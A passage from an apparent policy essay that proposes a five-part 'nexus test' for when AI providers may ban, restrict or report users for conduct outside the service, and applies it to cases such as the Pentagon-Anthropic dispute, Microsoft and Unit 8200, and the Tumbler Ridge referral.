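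But lawmakers may not act. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the government from buying Americans' personal data, and the Senate blocked it. Lawmakers may also pass a bad law. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* (Diab) warns that a legal duty would lead companies to send the police large numbers of ambiguous chats. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) proposes first making companies publish their standards and the number of reports they make. If those standards proved too strict, the government could then write uniform ones. This order seems sensible, because lawmakers cannot set a good threshold without knowing how the present ones work.

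Deferring to public authorities works worst when a public authority is the customer. If Microsoft had let the Israeli government decide whether Unit 8200 could store Palestinians' calls, it would have given the decision to the people who wanted the archive.

### Let the parties agree

Many of Anthropic's defenders relied on freedom of contract. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* points out that the Pentagon had accepted the disputed terms in the original agreement and was the party trying to change them. *An Open Letter to the Department of War and Congress*, written for technology founders, engineers and investors to sign, says that two parties who cannot agree should normally part ways.

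Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, whose author worked in the Trump administration when it expanded Anthropic's contract, points out that military suppliers already impose limits on use. A communications company may forbid the use of its system in certain countries, and a manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions. The author concedes that Anthropic's terms were somewhat different. Saying that a jet is not certified above a certain altitude is a technical warning, whereas forbidding the air force to fly it there is a policy. The author thinks the military should probably refuse such policies, but by cancelling the contract rather than punishing the supplier.

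This is a good answer for two organisations with lawyers and other options. It is less convincing for someone who clicks "accept" on a chatbot's terms, because the provider sets the limits and he cannot negotiate them. A contract also cannot settle what the parties owe to outsiders. The Palestinians whose calls were reportedly in the archive had no part in the agreement between Microsoft and the ministry.

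### The user's claim to be left alone

Suppose a nurse asks Claude to help her write an article in favour of assisted dying. She rejects half of its suggestions, adds cases from her own ward and publishes the article under her name. She has made the remaining sentences her own, much as a politician does with a speechwriter's. If Anthropic closed her account over the article, it would be punishing her for her opinions. Providers' own terms generally make users solely responsible for outputs. If a company would say the text is hers when somebody sues over it, it has a weak claim to authority over that text just because it dislikes what she published.

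A general-purpose tool is also valuable because its maker does not have to approve each use. Gorwa and Veale stress that the same model can support research and ordinary business as well as surveillance or abuse. A summary of an extremist group's arguments could go into a recruiting leaflet or a lesson on resisting recruitment, and the provider usually sees only the request. Even when the provider knows the purpose, people may disagree about whether it is good. A landlord and a tenants' union may ask for the same analysis of a lease, each to use against the other.

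These concerns are greater because a few companies serve hundreds of millions of people. If a newspaper refuses the nurse's article, she can send it to another. If the leading AI providers all adopted the same list of off-platform offences, changing provider would not help her, a danger that *Protect the Stack* also identifies in infrastructure. She might then avoid controversial subjects altogether. The complaint that nobody elected Dario Amodei is more persuasive coming from her than from the Pentagon, which can commission a model from another company.

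The best reply is that no one has a right to a particular company's help in harming others. A typist who discovers that her client is using his letters to cheat pensioners can refuse to type any more, and he can still write them himself. An AI provider is more like the typist than like a company that sells pens, because it does new work for each request. This reply justifies refusing the man with the demand letter, but not the nurse, who has harmed nobody.

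The reply would also weaken if people could no longer manage without a chatbot. EFF argues that what counts as internet infrastructure changes over time and may depend on the resources of the person losing access. A freelancer whose clients all require one company's model could lose her income if she lost her account.

Treating chatbots as public utilities would not protect a fraudster. Sitaraman's *Deplatforming*, a history of how railways, phone companies and banks have excluded people, reports that American law never gave customers an absolute right to service. Innkeepers had to accept all comers but could turn away thieves. Companies could also exclude people who did not pay, degraded the service or endangered others. But people were also excluded for offending public morality and for being Black. A provider therefore needs a short list of permitted reasons for refusing service as well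 as a fair procedure.

### A nexus test for AI providers

Nobody seems to have published a nexus test for AI providers. The following version combines rules that courts, federal agencies and Twitch apply to outside conduct. A provider would need to satisfy all five conditions before acting on what a user does elsewhere:

1. **A link to the service.** The user did the harm with an output, or his outside conduct shows what he is likely to do with the answers he is asking for.
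2. **Serious harm.** Somebody has suffered it, or specific facts make it reasonable to forecast. Offence and general unease are not enough.
3. **Evidence without general monitoring.** It comes from a victim, the police, public material, business records or a review of the account concerned, and makes the conduct more likely than not.
4. **A response that would make a difference.** The provider chooses the mildest measure that would stop the harm, delay it or help somebody else to stop it.
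5. **Notice and appeal.** The provider publishes the rule in advance, tells the user what he is supposed to have done, and has a person consider his reply. It may act first if waiting would be dangerous.

Requiring a link keeps providers out of people's private lives, and it also tends to limit them to cases where they can check at least part of the story. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that Twitch might try to police more than it could investigate, and an AI provider is no better than Twitch at investigating an assault in a hotel. But when someone complains about a letter the provider's model wrote, the provider may have the chat in its own records.

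The third condition needs interpretation. A search of stored chats for a sentence from the demand letter technically covers all users, but it follows up one complaint and shows staff only the chats that match. Software that scans every chat for signs of bad character would be general monitoring.

A case that meets the test would give a provider good reason to act. But the provider should not automatically be liable for failing to act, because that liability would give it the same incentive the California landlords had to turn away anyone who looked risky.

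### What should count as disruption

Schools may punish outside speech that substantially disrupts their work, but the test above refers to serious harm instead. "Disruption" is best kept for interference with the service itself, such as attacking the provider's computers, stealing other users' accounts or running so many fake accounts that the service slows down. A provider does not need to show harm to outsiders before stopping such conduct. Railways and phone companies could exclude customers for similar interference.

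Publicity is as poor a guide to harm for a provider as it is for an employer. Companies will be tempted to also count damage to their reputations, since a headline about a chatbot and a stalker can drive away customers. But under a reputation test, OpenAI would have more reason to ban a journalist who used ChatGPT to analyse leaked documents about the company than a fraudster nobody has heard of, because the journalist could do far more damage to its name.

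Public pressure can also produce hasty decisions. EFF recounts how Cloudflare first resisted a campaign to drop the forum Kiwi Farms, then dropped it 48 hours later. After an earlier removal, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he had woken up "in a bad mood" and added, "No one should have that power." Bad publicity can still be a useful sign that somebody may have been hurt.

### The test applied

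The first three cases below are invented.

| Case | Link | Serious harm | Evidence without general monitoring | Useful response | Notice and appeal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False demand letter | Yes, if the victim can trace it | Yes | Yes, from the victim | Yes | Possible | The provider should ban the sender and give the police what they need to find him. |
| Fertiliser questions and a public threat | Yes | Forecast | Yes, if somebody reports the posts | Yes | Only afterwards | The provider should stop answering these questions and tell the police. |
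| Tax cheat who plans his meals | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Irrelevant | The provider should leave his account alone. |
| Fake Biden call | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a public recording | Little by then | Vague notice | ElevenLabs had grounds to suspend the magician, but helping investigators find his client mattered more. |
| Burke Institute | Yes | Limited | Yes, starting from public posts | Partly | No outside review described | The harm barely justifies a ban, though using ChatGPT from Russia was a separate ground. |
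| Jane Doe's former boyfriend | Yes | Yes | Yes, from her report | Partly | Possible after a temporary limit | OpenAI should have restricted the account in November and then heard his side. |
| Tumbler Ridge | Account, yes; outputs, unknown | Disputed forecast | No | Perhaps | Not before a referral | The test would have kept OpenAI from calling the police, which seems wrong. |
| Unit 8200 | Yes | Yes, if the reports are right | Yes, from business records and journalists | Little | Ministry could respond | Microsoft had good reason to withdraw the services, although the archive had probably moved. |
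| Pentagon and Claude | No forbidden use shown | None shown | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | The test cannot settle a dispute about what a customer may do in future. |

The test works best for the demand letter and for Doe, because in both cases a victim can show the provider something its model wrote. The neighbour would still have to find the right company. Providers could help by running a shared address where people can send suspicious letters, and checking each one against their own records.

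### Where the test misfires

The nexus test fails most seriously in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI didn't need the test to ban Van Rootselaar, since she had broken its rules inside ChatGPT, but the test does apply to the decision about whether to call the police. According to CIPPIC, some employees thought her messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the police. The test's third condition would have forbidden the call, because OpenAI had found those messages by scanning everyone's chats.

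Diab notes that the police already knew about her mental health crises and had once seized guns from her home, which they returned after the lawful owner petitioned for them. He uses this to show that OpenAI knew far less than the police did, but it also strengthens the case for calling them.

American courts often exclude evidence from illegal searches to discourage the police from making them, and accept that some guilty people will go free. Applying the same rule to a provider would be too dangerous when a trained reviewer has just read a credible threat to kill. The third condition should therefore limit what a provider goes looking for, with an exception for threats to life that it has already found and reviewed. A company could abuse this exception by scanning everything and justifying the scan by what it found. The exception should cover only a referral or a temporary restriction,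 never a permanent ban for outside conduct, and the provider should publish how often it uses the exception.

The Unit 8200 case shows a different problem with the fourth condition, that a response must make a difference. A customer with plenty of other suppliers can always argue that refusing him is pointless, so even the worst customers would be hard to refuse if they were rich enough. The condition should therefore not stop a company from withdrawing its own help. It makes more sense for measures that intrude further into a person's life, such as public exposure or a call to the police, which should have some prospect of doing good.

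The Biden call shows the risk of judging an account instead of a person. Paul Carpenter made the recording, but he said he had not known what his client would do with it. A school normally knows which pupil posted an insult, whereas an AI provider may be able to identify only the contractor. ElevenLabs could have suspended him, asked who had ordered the recording and restored his access if it could verify his answer. A permanent ban should require some sign that the user knew about the harm or ignored an obvious risk.

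The requirement of serious harm may be too strict in the Burke Institute case. A hundred small campaigns could mislead many people even if none reached a large audience alone. A provider could add up the harm from accounts the same people control, but it should not treat everyone who promotes a similar opinion as one campaign. Some covert propaganda would get through, but that is probably better than letting a company ban people for political posts that hardly anyone read.

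The dispute with the Pentagon needs a different kind of rule, because Anthropic was setting conditions before any misuse had occurred. Freedom of contract works for a customer that can negotiate and go elsewhere, but it is still useful to ask how closely Claude's use is linked to the conduct Anthropic objects to. Anthropic could reasonably refuse to let Claude control an autonomous weapon. It would have had a much weaker case for refusing to supply Claude for payroll until the Pentagon gave up autonomous weapons altogether.

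No version of the test helps much once a user has downloaded a model's weights, and the developer may not be able to rely on its licence either. Klyman cites an argument that developers cannot sue people who received the model from another licensee, and that the licensee who passed it on has no duty to enforce the restrictions. If that is right, the developer's authority over those users ends at the edge of its platform.
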